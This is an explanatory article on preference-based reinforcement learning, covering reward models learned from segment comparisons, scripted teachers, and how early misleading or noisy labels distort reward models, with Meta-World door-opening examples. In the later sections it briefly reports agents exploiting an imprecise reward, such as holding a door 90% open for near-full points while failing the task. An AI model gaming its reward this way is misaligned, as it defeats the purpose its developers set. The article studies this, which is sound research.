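# Misaligned preference labels in early training and their effect on reward models and query selection

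## How an agent learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, when nobody has written down a usable measure of good behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment at each step, takes an action and collects a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to maximise the total reward. An engineer has to write the reward function beforehand, which can take a lot of work. For instance, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) notes that a real robot may need accelerometers to detect that a door is opening. Even then, the agent may find a way to collect reward that the engineer never intended. Preference-based methods replace the hand-written function with a teacher. The teacher watches two short clips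 of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and then supplies the reward. Developers use the same idea to fine-tune language models.

One example is door opening, one of a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. *Meta-World* (2019) describes the task as opening a door with a revolving joint, where the door's position varies. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 500 steps. At each step, the agent receives 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the door, and outputs four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to set its fingers.

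Meta-World measures performance on this task in two ways. The first is a yes-or-no test of success, which the agent passes if the door comes within 0.08 simulator units of its target position. The second is a hand-written reward for every step, which Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) write out in *Residual Reward Models*. It gives up to 2 points for a gripper that is ready at the handle, up to 8 for progress in opening the door, and a fixed 10 once the door reaches its target. The sum of these points over a clip or an episode is the ground-truth return. An agent that learns from preferences does not observe the points or the test result.

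### The training loop

At first the agent moves its arm more or less aimlessly, and the replay buffer stores every step. At fixed intervals, the query sampler selects pairs of segments from this buffer to show the teacher. A segment is a short run of consecutive states and actions, and each pair is a query. The sampler may draw pairs at random or favour those for which the predictions of several reward models differ. The teacher answers each query by choosing one of the two segments. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the policy trains on the rewards the model now predicts. The agent then acts under its new policy, which produces new behaviour for the next round of queries.

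For the door task, Lee and colleagues used segments of 10 steps and made 64 queries every 2,400 steps (a little under five episodes). They set total budgets of 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 queries. At that rate, the smallest budget runs out after about 94,000 steps, so all of its labels compare segments from roughly the agent's first 200 attempts at the door.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the deep-learning version of this loop. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from preferences in small domains or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds. With 700 labels per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The first queries compared clips from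 an untrained policy. The researchers then reduced the query rate in inverse proportion to the elapsed steps, which concentrated the labels near the start of training.

In another test, the teacher answered questions only at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The process runs as a loop mainly because the teacher needs to see what the agent does later in training.

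PEBBLE made the loop more efficient. Christiano and colleagues had trained the policy only on new experience, because stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. Lee, Smith and Abbeel kept the old experience in PEBBLE and recomputed the reward of every stored step after each update. They also let the agent explore without any task reward before the first query. On six Meta-World tasks, including the door task, their agents matched one trained directly on the ground-truth reward. Much later work builds on PEBBLE. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) links it to later methods for choosing better queries and handling noisy preferences and ties, and Cao and colleagues adopted its reward-model design.

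### From a choice to a reward

Suppose the teacher compares segment A, in which the gripper closes in on the handle, with segment B, in which it swings away. The teacher picks A. To turn this choice into a reward for each step, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat R(A)$ for the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over the steps of A. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

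$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two reward sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the teacher made:

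$$L = -\left[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

The label $(y_A, y_B)$ is (1, 0) if the teacher picks A, (0, 1) for B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The full loss is the average or sum of the losses on each label.

A new reward model might predict 0.02 per step for A and 0.07 per step for B. Over 10 steps the sums are 0.2 and 0.7, so the model gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.38. If the teacher chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.38$, about 0.97. Training then raises the predicted rewards along A and lowers them along B, with a gradient proportional to $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$. If the sums move to 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of A rises to 0.65, the loss falls to 0.44 and the gradient factor falls to 0.35. If the teacher had chosen B, training would have lowered the rewards along A and raised them along B.

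The label records only which segment won, so the network has to infer from many comparisons how large the margin was and which of the ten steps mattered. Because the loss depends only on the label and the network's prediction, a narrow win has the same effect on the loss as a clear one when the prediction is the same.

Christiano and colleagues slightly reduced the effect of contrary labels by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$. A contrary label then adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, however confident the model is. The loss in *PEBBLE* does not include this adjustment.

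### Scripted teachers

In some of the 2017 experiments, people answered the queries. Contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per query, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. At that speed, 10,000 queries would take 8 to 14 hours, and the ten runs behind each of PEBBLE's learning curves would take 80 to 140 hours. Most researchers therefore use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. It answers immediately and costs almost nothing, and researchers can use the same reward to evaluate the trained agent.

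A scripted teacher is an imperfect substitute for a person, because people depart from the return in ways that sometimes help the agent. On the simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on a walking robot named Ant. Human answers worked better there, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. The evidence is thin, since each human condition was a single run.

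To study less reliable teachers without hiring people, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark around a scripted teacher with adjustable flaws. It prefers segment A to segment B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^A_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^A_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r^B_t\right)}$$

Here $r_t$ is the ground-truth reward at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps in a segment. $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the larger sum, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight earlier steps keep. The teacher reverses its answer with probability $\varepsilon$, discards a query if both returns fall below $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, and declares a tie if the returns differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$. Each named teacher differs from the oracle in one of these five settings.

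| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Picks the higher return |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs more often the closer the two returns are |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the opposite answer one time in ten |
| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Discards the query if both returns are low |
| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Answers (0.5, 0.5) if the returns are close |
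| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the segment |

When the returns of two segments differ by 1 point, the stochastic teacher picks the better one 73% of the time, and when they differ by 5 points, 99% of the time. In the 25-step segments that B-Pref uses for Meta-World, the myopic teacher gives the first step about 8% of the weight it gives the last step.

The thresholds of the Skip and Equal teachers move with the agent. In the experiments Lee and colleagues set them to

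$$\delta = 0.1 \cdot \frac{H}{T} \cdot R_{\text{avg}}$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the agent's current average return. The threshold is thus a tenth of what the agent earns, on average, over a segment of that length. This matters early in training. The Skip teacher is meant to represent someone who throws out a pair because neither clip contains the desired behaviour. But if the average attempt is a failure, a typical failed clip still earns about ten times the threshold, and the Skip teacher answers the query anyway.

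### Three faults in a label

Some labels are wrong by accident, and these errors are called label noise. Of 100 similar comparisons, the Mistake teacher will answer about 90 correctly. The reward model fits these labels best by predicting a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 between the two sums. This gap is smaller than it would be with perfect labels, but the order is right, and further labels reinforce it.

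Labels can also go wrong when two clips are about equally good. Suppose the gripper moves through empty air in both clips, a centimetre nearer to the door in one of them. The teacher's answer reveals little or nothing about opening doors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) argue that human teachers are prone to err when two clips look alike or differ only in a barely visible detail, and that non-experts may not reliably notice the similarity. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. The B-Pref oracle has neither option. It resolves an exact tie in favour of the second segment and gives a near-tie a full-strength label. If the teacher settles close calls more or less at random, the label is noise and the query is wasted, but a habit such as always favouring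 the clip with the calmer arm does more damage.

Label bias is a consistent preference for the wrong thing. For example, a teacher might always pick the clip with the gripper nearer to the door handle, even when the arm in the other clip is pushing the door open by its edge. Those labels are misaligned because they favour the clip that is less useful for achieving task success. Collecting more of them does not help, because the reward model fits the preference for nearness more closely and nothing in the data contradicts it.

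Noise and bias are not always clearly distinct. Li and colleagues describe errors whose probability depends on features of the two clips. If that probability is the same for every pair, the errors are random flips. In one of their variants, though, the teacher reverses the label on every pair of clips for which the reward model predicts nearly equal returns. Because those labels are always wrong, repeating the question would not average out the errors.

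All six B-Pref teachers compute their answers from the same ground-truth reward. The Oracle teacher always prefers the segment with the higher return. The Stochastic and Mistake teachers add random error, the Skip and Equal teachers sometimes decline to choose, and the Myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a segment. None of them models the case where the return itself ranks two segments in the wrong order. Even the Oracle's labels are right about the task only where a higher return means a more useful segment.

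That condition has failed before. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report that for some tasks, optimising the benchmark's original reward would never have produced a policy with a high success rate. The designers wrote new rewards, and a standard learning algorithm trained on them reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. This is good evidence about how an agent performs after 20 million steps, but it doesn't show how well the same rewards rank two ten-step clips when the door stays shut in both.

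## Why return and task success come apart early in training

Two segments in which the door stays shut can still earn different returns, because the Meta-World reward gives partial credit for steps towards the goal. Designers add this credit so that the agent can learn. If the agent earned points only for opening the door, almost every early attempt would score zero, and the scores would not distinguish promising actions from useless ones. Researchers call a reward with partial credit dense, and a reward given only for success sparse. A scripted teacher uses the dense reward to decide which of two failed segments is better, rather than to learn the task.

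### How partial credits rank failures

Until the door reaches its target, the door reward has roughly this form:

$$r_t = 2g_t + 8d_t$$

Here $g_t$ rises from 0 to 1 as the gripper gets into position at the handle, and $d_t$ rises from 0 to 1 as the door opens. If the door stays shut in both segments, $d_t$ is the same throughout and drops out of the comparison:

$$R(A) - R(B) = 2\left(\sum_t g^A_t - \sum_t g^B_t\right)$$

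The teacher then prefers the segment in which the gripper is better placed at the handle. As long as the agent rarely moves the door, most of the teacher's labels are about reaching the handle, and very few are about opening the door.

The ranking can also be wrong when the door moves. In an invented example with 10-step segments, the gripper in segment A hovers beside the handle throughout, with $g_t = 0.9$, and earns 1.8 points per step, or 18 in total. In segment B, the arm misses the handle, hooks the edge of the door and jerks it a quarter of the way open during the last four steps. The gripper is badly placed, with $g_t = 0.25$, so its position earns only 5 points over the segment. The moving door adds 2 points in each of the last four steps, for a total of 13.

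The Oracle teacher prefers the hovering arm, and the Stochastic teacher prefers it 99% of the time. The Myopic teacher also prefers it, even though the door moves at the end of the other segment, because the weighted total is 11.7 for hovering and 10.1 for the other segment. In general, hovering wins whenever its average lead in $g$ is more than four times the other segment's average lead in $d$.

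Whether this label is misaligned depends on what the agent can already do, so the same answer to the same query can help at one stage of training and hurt at a later one. An agent that moves its arm aimlessly, far from the handle, first needs to learn to reach it, and the hovering arm is a good example to learn from. Once the agent hovers in most attempts, it gains little from another label that favors hovering, and the label counts against the one segment in which the door moved.

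The motions that earn credit also depend on the version of the benchmark. According to McLean and colleagues, the designers of the original Meta-World wrote one reward for picking up an object and placing it at a goal. It led the gripper through a fixed sequence: move above the object and open, descend, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, and descend again. For other tasks, the designers deleted the steps that did not apply.

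The second version, which includes the door reward above, was meant to avoid motions that raise the reward without helping the agent pass the success test. Each of its rewards combines several conditions, such as the gripper holding the object. A condition's score is 1 when the agent meets it and falls gradually towards 0 as the agent gets further from meeting it. Once the agent meets a condition, that condition no longer affects the ranking. This removes some arbitrary preferences between failures, but not all of them. Early in training the agent meets few of the conditions, so its return comes mostly from partial scores, and a small difference in distance can decide the label.

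The rewrite also changed the scale. For picking and placing, the old reward ran from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step, and the new one runs from 0 to 10. On a set of ten tasks, PaCo, one of the multi-task methods McLean and colleagues tested, reached 26% success with the old rewards and 74% with the new ones. They think the gain probably came from similar scales across tasks, which make future reward easier to predict. This benefit does not extend to preference labels, which can change only if the shape of the reward changes. A teacher that always picks the larger return gives the same answers if every reward is multiplied by 100.

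### How few pairs show a success

Suppose a share $p$ of the segments in the replay buffer shows the door at its target, and the query sampler draws two segments at random. Both show success with probability $p^2$, neither does with probability $(1-p)^2$, and exactly one does with probability $2p(1-p)$. The query compares success directly with failure only in the last case.

| Share of segments showing success | Pairs of one success and one failure | Pairs of two failures | Expected success–failure pairs in 64 queries |
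|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 98% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 32 |

At $p = 0.01$, a round of 64 queries contains about one such pair, and 28% of rounds contain none.

The share of segments that show success is usually smaller than the share of episodes that succeed. If 2% of episodes succeed and the door is at its target for the last quarter of each successful episode, 0.5% of segments show success, and about 1% of random pairs contain one success and one failure.

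How long success stays rare varies a lot between tasks. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates at four points in training for agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on each of ten Meta-World tasks. The door-opening agent succeeded in 2% of episodes after 30,000 steps, 41% after 50,000 and 83% after 70,000. Even the smallest query budget in PEBBLE lasts about 94,000 steps, so if an agent learned from preferences that quickly, much of the budget would be used after success had become common. The drawer-opening agent learned far more slowly. It succeeded in only 8% of episodes after 210,000 steps, by which time a budget of 5,000 queries would have run out at the door task's query rate. The agent inserting a peg into a hole was still at 4% after 340,000 steps.

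### What a short segment leaves out

A segment also may not show how its episode ended. For example, the gripper might stay at the handle for 200 steps in two attempts, then pull the door open in one and drift away in the other. Segments from those 200 steps look the same and earn the same return, so neither a program nor a person could tell from them which attempt succeeded.

PEBBLE's 10-step segments each cover 2% of a 500-step episode. If the door reaches its target somewhere in the middle, a randomly placed segment has about a 2% chance of including that moment. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) used 64-step segments from 250-step episodes, which raises the chance to about 34%.

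Segments from after the success are easier to recognise because the door is open and the reward is 10 at every step. The reward model can learn from them that an open door is valuable, even though the arm may be doing nothing. Cho and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier dataset cut each episode off after success to keep such segments from dominating the data, but they kept the full episodes. Choosing whether to cut episodes off changes $p$ without changing the agent's skill.

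On some tasks, the early part of an episode earns almost no reward. In Bin Picking, where the arm moves an object from one bin to another, Cho and colleagues plotted the ground-truth reward of 5,000 samples and found that most of it came on completion. They argue that comparing returns on this task therefore gives little information about segments from the beginning or middle of an attempt. Failed attempts at Bin Picking have nearly the same return, unlike those on the door task, where the worse failure can have the higher return.

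Longer segments show the outcome more often, but they make it harder to tell which step mattered. Taranovic and colleagues consider single-step segments too short for a reliable judgement because they give the viewer so little context. Yet when they trained policies on the learned value of each step, performance fell sharply as the segments grew longer, and most of the drop had occurred by about 16 steps. Performance was much more stable with their own method, which trains the policy on scores for whole segments.

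### Why ranking failures can still help

The arm usually has to reach the door before opening it, so a label that favours reaching can be good guidance. When no attempt succeeds, a teacher who judged only success would call every pair a tie, and the reward model would learn nothing. The hand-written return at least includes the designers' knowledge of which failures are closer to the goal.

An experiment in a different setting supports partial credit. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to complete tasks on synthetic websites, such as placing an order. The agents completed 58.7% of tasks on websites they had not seen before when training gave partial credit for progress, compared with 42.6% when it did not.

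The benefit of dense rewards depends on the task. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared dense and sparse rewards on Meta-World. One existing method solved reaching and pushing every time with either type of reward. Even with dense rewards, the best method succeeded at picking up and placing an object only 44.5% of the time.

These agents, however, trained on the reward itself rather than on preference labels. An agent that receives the door reward directly learns the size of each credit. Once it moves the door, the credit of up to 8 soon outweighs the 2 points for waiting at the handle. A label records only the order of two segments. If the door stays shut in all of them, the reward model cannot learn from the labels that opening is worth four times as much as reaching. Partial credit can therefore work well as a reward but still be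 a poor basis for early labels.

### How far return and success diverge in experiments

Many experiments use both return and success rate. In B-Pref, for example, the scripted teachers choose by return, but Lee and colleagues grade the agents on manipulation tasks by success rate. The reason is that reward values do not directly indicate how successful a policy is, as *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) explains, citing the Meta-World designers.

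The four training points, or checkpoints, in the PAWS data give a view of the early stage. Four of the ten tasks illustrate the range:

| Task | First checkpoint: return, success | Second | Third | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | 462, 2% | 708, 41% | 1,314, 83% | 1,994, 100% |
| Drawer Open | 1,279, 8% | 1,535, 61% | 1,640, 76% | 1,786, 91% |
| Sweep Into | 142, 0% | 490, 52% | 1,176, 81% | 1,958, 97% |
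| Window Close | 240, 5% | 669, 48% | 906, 14% | 1,524, 99% |

Return and success usually rise together. Across ten tasks with four checkpoints each, the checkpoint with the higher return also has the higher success rate in 58 of 60 within-task comparisons. This is good evidence for return as a measure of whole policies. But Taranovic and colleagues chose checkpoints that span a wide range of skill, and each return is an average over complete episodes, which makes the checkpoints much easier to rank than two short segments from the same unskilled agent.

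The same data show that an agent can earn a large share of the best return while rarely succeeding. At the first checkpoint, eight of the ten agents succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes, and their returns ranged from 7% of the best checkpoint's return on Sweep Into to 72% on Drawer Open. Similar shares of the best return can also come with very different success rates. On Door Open, 66% of the best return came with 83% success, while on Drawer Open, 72% came with only 8%.

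The policy at the first Door Open checkpoint may be hovering. If its episodes lasted 250 steps, as they did for Cho and colleagues, whose setup follows the same earlier study, its 462 points average about 1.8 per step. That is close to the 2 points per step that a gripper earns when in position at a closed door. This evidence is only suggestive, since a mixture of other behaviours could produce the same average.

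Window Close has the clearest reversal. Between 70,000 and 80,000 steps, the return rose by about a third while success fell from 48% to 14%. The later agent may have moved the window most of the way in nearly every episode, whereas the earlier one closed it fully in about half and made little progress in the rest. Each task had only one training run, so it's hard to say how common such reversals are.

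Taranovic and colleagues also report return and success rate for agents that learned from comparisons. Two variants of their method, with different neural networks for scoring segments, were each trained on peg insertion with 50 comparisons. The average return was 505 for one and 814 for the other, but their success rates were 23% and 24%. The difference in return is well outside the reported uncertainty over ten runs. With 500 comparisons, the returns were much closer, at 1,545 and 1,463, and the success rates were 82% and 81%.

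This comparison needs some caution because Taranovic and colleagues report the peak of each smoothed learning curve, so the best return and the best success rate may come from different points in training. Their table of returns also repeats some entries across methods and tasks, which looks like a copying error. They conclude that the methods rank largely the same on each task by either measure.

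Cho and colleagues' method, which learns a policy directly from comparisons and takes into account which policy produced each segment, achieved the highest return on Door Open but a relatively low success rate. On each of their four datasets, its success rate was 6 to 10 percentage points below that of the most successful method. They attribute this to an imprecise reward that the agent could exploit. The simplified door reward shows how this could happen. An agent that holds the handle and always stops with the door 90% open gets 9.2 points per step, almost as much as the 10 for success, but fails every time if 90% is outside the target range.

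The Door Open result shows that higher return can come with less success on a task where early labels matter. It doesn't show that return-based labels misled the agent, because a critic supplied the labels by estimating regret instead of adding up rewards. The result also comes from a later stage than this section covers, since the policies that generated the data already succeeded about 20% or 50% of the time.

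Success rates are not fully comparable between papers. Many Meta-World tests check whether an object is within a set distance of its goal; *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) gives 5 cm as an example. The 2020 study of dense and sparse rewards counts an episode as a success if it passes the test at any step, while *Chunking the Critic* (2025) requires a pass at the final step. If an arm shuts a window and then drags it open again, the episode is a success under the first rule but a failure under the second, even though its return is the same.

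### Testing a dense reward against success

Zhang and colleagues checked directly whether partial credit predicted success for their web agents. Their progress score is the weighted share of intermediate conditions that the agent has met, such as visiting a required page or creating the right record:

$$\Psi(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each $\phi_i$ is 1 if the website's internal state $s$ meets condition $i$, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task, plus half of any change in $\Psi$, minus small penalties for invalid updates and for each step it takes.

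Unlike the door reward, this design rewards changes in progress, so the credits within a segment add up to half the difference between progress at its end and at its start. A web agent that waits at a halfway point gets no reward for waiting. Under the same rule, the hovering arm in the invented example would score zero for progress and the clumsy pull would score above zero, which would reverse the label. The web conditions are also necessary for completing the task, whereas an arm can open a door by its edge without being in position at the handle.

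To test the score, Zhang and colleagues collected attempts from partly trained agents and compared the final progress with the outcome. They used several measures:

- A calibration curve plots the success rate at each level of progress. If the score is well calibrated, about 70% of attempts that end with a score of 0.7 succeed. The expected calibration error summarises the gap between the two.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.
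- Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores follows the order of the outcomes.
- The high-progress failure rate is the share of failures among attempts with a score above 0.8.

The score based on the website's internal state was almost perfectly calibrated. A simpler score based on visible activity, such as clicks and form entries, was high for many failures. A language model that judged the screen did better than the activity score but overestimated progress when a page looked right and the database behind it was wrong.

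The same measures could show how well the door return predicts success, but two of them need care early in training. When only a share $p$ of attempts succeeds, even a score that ranks every success above every failure, without ties, has a Spearman correlation with success of only $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. At 1% success that is 0.17, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the reward is poor. AUROC has no such ceiling, but it only compares successes with failures. At 1% success, 98% of random pairs contain two failures, and even a high AUROC doesn't show how well the return ranks those pairs.

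Testing the labels requires a finer measure than whether the segment itself shows success. One option is to restart the simulator many times from the last state of each segment, let the current policy continue, and count how often the door opens. If segments with higher returns also led to more successes, ranking failures by return would be sound guidance for that policy. If the door never opened after hovering but sometimes opened after the clumsy pull, the labels would be misaligned.

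## What wrong labels do to the reward model and the policy

A misaligned label first affects the reward model, then the policy, and then later queries. Simple algebra describes the effect on the reward model. Evidence about the effects on the policy and later queries comes from experiments, most of which add errors throughout training rather than only at the start.

### How one label changes the reward

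Let $\Delta = \hat R(A) - \hat R(B)$ be the predicted margin between two segments, and $P$ the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is the predicted probability minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = P - y_A$$

Training moves the margin in the opposite direction, so the margin grows if the teacher picks A. The same factor scales the change in the network's weights $\theta$:

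$$\nabla_\theta L = (P - y_A)\left(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \hat r^A_t - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \hat r^B_t\right)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$. The factor is the same for all ten steps of a segment, whether or not they influenced the teacher's choice. The formula contains neither the ground-truth return nor task success, so training uses right and wrong labels in the same way.

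A wrong label often has a larger effect on the reward model than a right one. If the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.9, the gradient is scaled by 0.1 for a right label and by 0.9 for a wrong one, so one wrong label offsets nine right ones.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Suppose A is the better segment, and the teacher gets pairs of this kind wrong with probability $e$. The average label is $1-e$ and the average slope is $P-(1-e)$. The slope reaches zero at $P = 1-e$, which corresponds to a margin of

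$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

This ideal margin shrinks as $e$ grows, but it stays positive until half the labels are wrong. Errors also reduce the information each label carries about the margin. For a pair that the model cannot yet tell apart, an error rate of $e$ multiplies that information by about $(1-2e)^2$.

| Wrong labels | Ideal margin | Predicted probability of the right answer | Clean labels that 1,000 such labels are worth |
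|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | Approaches 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.90 | 640 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.85 | 0.30 | 160, for the wrong order |

When a teacher is forced to choose between two equally good segments and picks at random, the labels average 0.5. Many such labels for the same pair correctly bring the margin between the two rewards to zero. But the teacher usually sees a given pair only once, and a single forced choice pushes the rewards apart in a random direction.

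A large network can memorise these accidents. The reward networks in B-Pref have three layers of 256 units, which comes to about 140,000 weights with the 43 inputs of the door task (39 for the state and 4 for the action). PEBBLE used at most 10,000 queries for that task. The network can therefore fit the labels of individual clips instead of averaging over similar clips. A tie label avoids the problem, because its factor of $P - 0.5$ always moves the margin towards zero.

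Biased labels don't average out. If a teacher prefers the hovering gripper to the clumsy pull in 70% of such pairs, the model learns to give the pull a 0.30 probability of being preferred. More labels bring the prediction closer to 0.30, not to 0.5. If the teacher always prefers hovering, the margin in favor of hovering can grow without limit, and each new label makes the model more confident in the wrong preference.

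Random noise and bias can produce the same overall error rate. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, the ideal reward model still ranks every kind of pair correctly. If the 100 wrong labels are instead on the only pairs in which the door moves, the ideal model ranks the other 900 correctly but reverses every pair about opening the door. Early errors are more likely to cluster in this way, because they come from a return that consistently favours certain failures.

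### What wrong answers cost in B-Pref

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues trained agents with each of the six scripted teachers on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. They tested PEBBLE and a version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer algorithm for training the policy. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers.

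These teachers make random errors, so an ideal reward model would still rank the segments correctly. This is clearest for the Stochastic teacher, which chooses according to the same Bradley-Terry formula that the loss assumes. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough network, the reward model would recover the true differences in return. The harm must come from having few labels, or from what the agent does while the reward model is still imperfect.

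Labels were scarce on the walking tasks, where budgets ranged from 500 to 2,000 queries. By the formula above, 1,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, are about as useful as 640 correct ones. That loss alone seems too small to explain a large drop in performance, so memorisation or the training loop probably contributes too.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. This limits the ideal margin between the rewards to about 2.9, but a reversed label still pushes them the wrong way. In a test with 500 queries and the Mistake teacher on one of the walking tasks, smoothing helped only slightly.

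The most relevant result for early training comes from Quadruped, the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot. Agents did better with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the Oracle, whose answers always matched the return. The gradient suggests that this is because the Oracle's full-strength label on a near-tie widens the gap between the predicted rewards as if the difference were large, whereas the Equal teacher's tie label keeps them close together. A label that is correct about the return can therefore still make the reward model overstate how much the difference matters.

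Both teachers applied their thresholds throughout training, so this finding is not specific to the start. It also comes from one task, and the advantage did not hold across the whole benchmark.

### Why language-model reward models tolerate more flips

Reward models for language models appear far less sensitive to wrong labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels at random in four public datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

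The contrast with B-Pref comes partly from what each study measured. Shen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reward models and did not train policies on them, whereas B-Pref measured the agent's performance. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, and random flips leave that order intact. Shen and colleagues found that, as the formula for the ideal margin implies, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 without reversing.

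Reporting accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy also understates the drop, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 62% keeps 89% of its accuracy but loses 8 of its 20 percentage points above chance.

The amount of data probably helps too. The four datasets range from about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. With 30% of labels reversed, 100,000 labels are equivalent to about 16,000 clean ones. Shen and colleagues found that about 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, were enough for good results on a general benchmark of reward models. At the same error rate, a robot's reward model with 1,000 labels would have the equivalent of 160 clean ones.

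Pretraining may be another reason. A language model already has features that separate, for example, relevant answers from irrelevant ones. Reward training mostly has to find which of these features matter, so errors on similar answers can cancel. The networks in B-Pref start from random weights and learn their features from the same few labels.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% of its best accuracy, while the smallest model kept 89%, so size alone gave no protection. A version of the larger model with further training as a chat assistant kept 93%, but its developers had used part of the same dataset in that training.

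The language-model datasets were also fixed in advance, so a wrong label could not change which answers appeared in later comparisons. Wrong labels can affect later comparisons when an agent collects its own clips.

### When the chance of error depends on the pair

In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Luo, Ge and colleagues tested ambiguous labels in a synthetic problem with two possible actions. They trained on 16,384 comparisons and, in between 10% and 80% of these, replaced the true probability of preferring one action with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, which made the labels little better than coin tosses. They measured regret, the reward lost by following the learned model instead of choosing the better action. As the share of ambiguous labels rose, regret increased and varied more between runs.

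The replacement probabilities favoured neither action, so they did not change which action an ideal model would prefer. Replacing 80% of the probabilities turns a true probability of 0.98 into an average of about 0.60. The added regret therefore comes from limited data, and even 16,000 labels did not remove it.

Luo and colleagues also derived a bound on regret that depends on how clear the preferences are:

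$$\text{regret} \le c\left(\text{squared error of the learned reward}\right)^{\frac{1}{3-2\alpha}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ approaches 1 when nearly all preferences are clear and 0 when there is no such guarantee. If we ignore the constant $c$, a squared error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.22 at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The same reward error can therefore do more harm when choices are close, as is often the case between two failed attempts.

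These ambiguous labels were spread evenly over the data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, studied errors whose probability $\rho(x)$ depends on the example $x$. They split the expected loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{noise}}(x)\right]$$

Where $\rho(x)$ is high, the gradient comes mostly from the wrong label. Pan and colleagues work with ratings of single answers, but the same averaging applies to pairs, where the wrong label dominates once $\rho(x)$ exceeds one half. This can happen in some regions of a dataset even if its average error rate is low.

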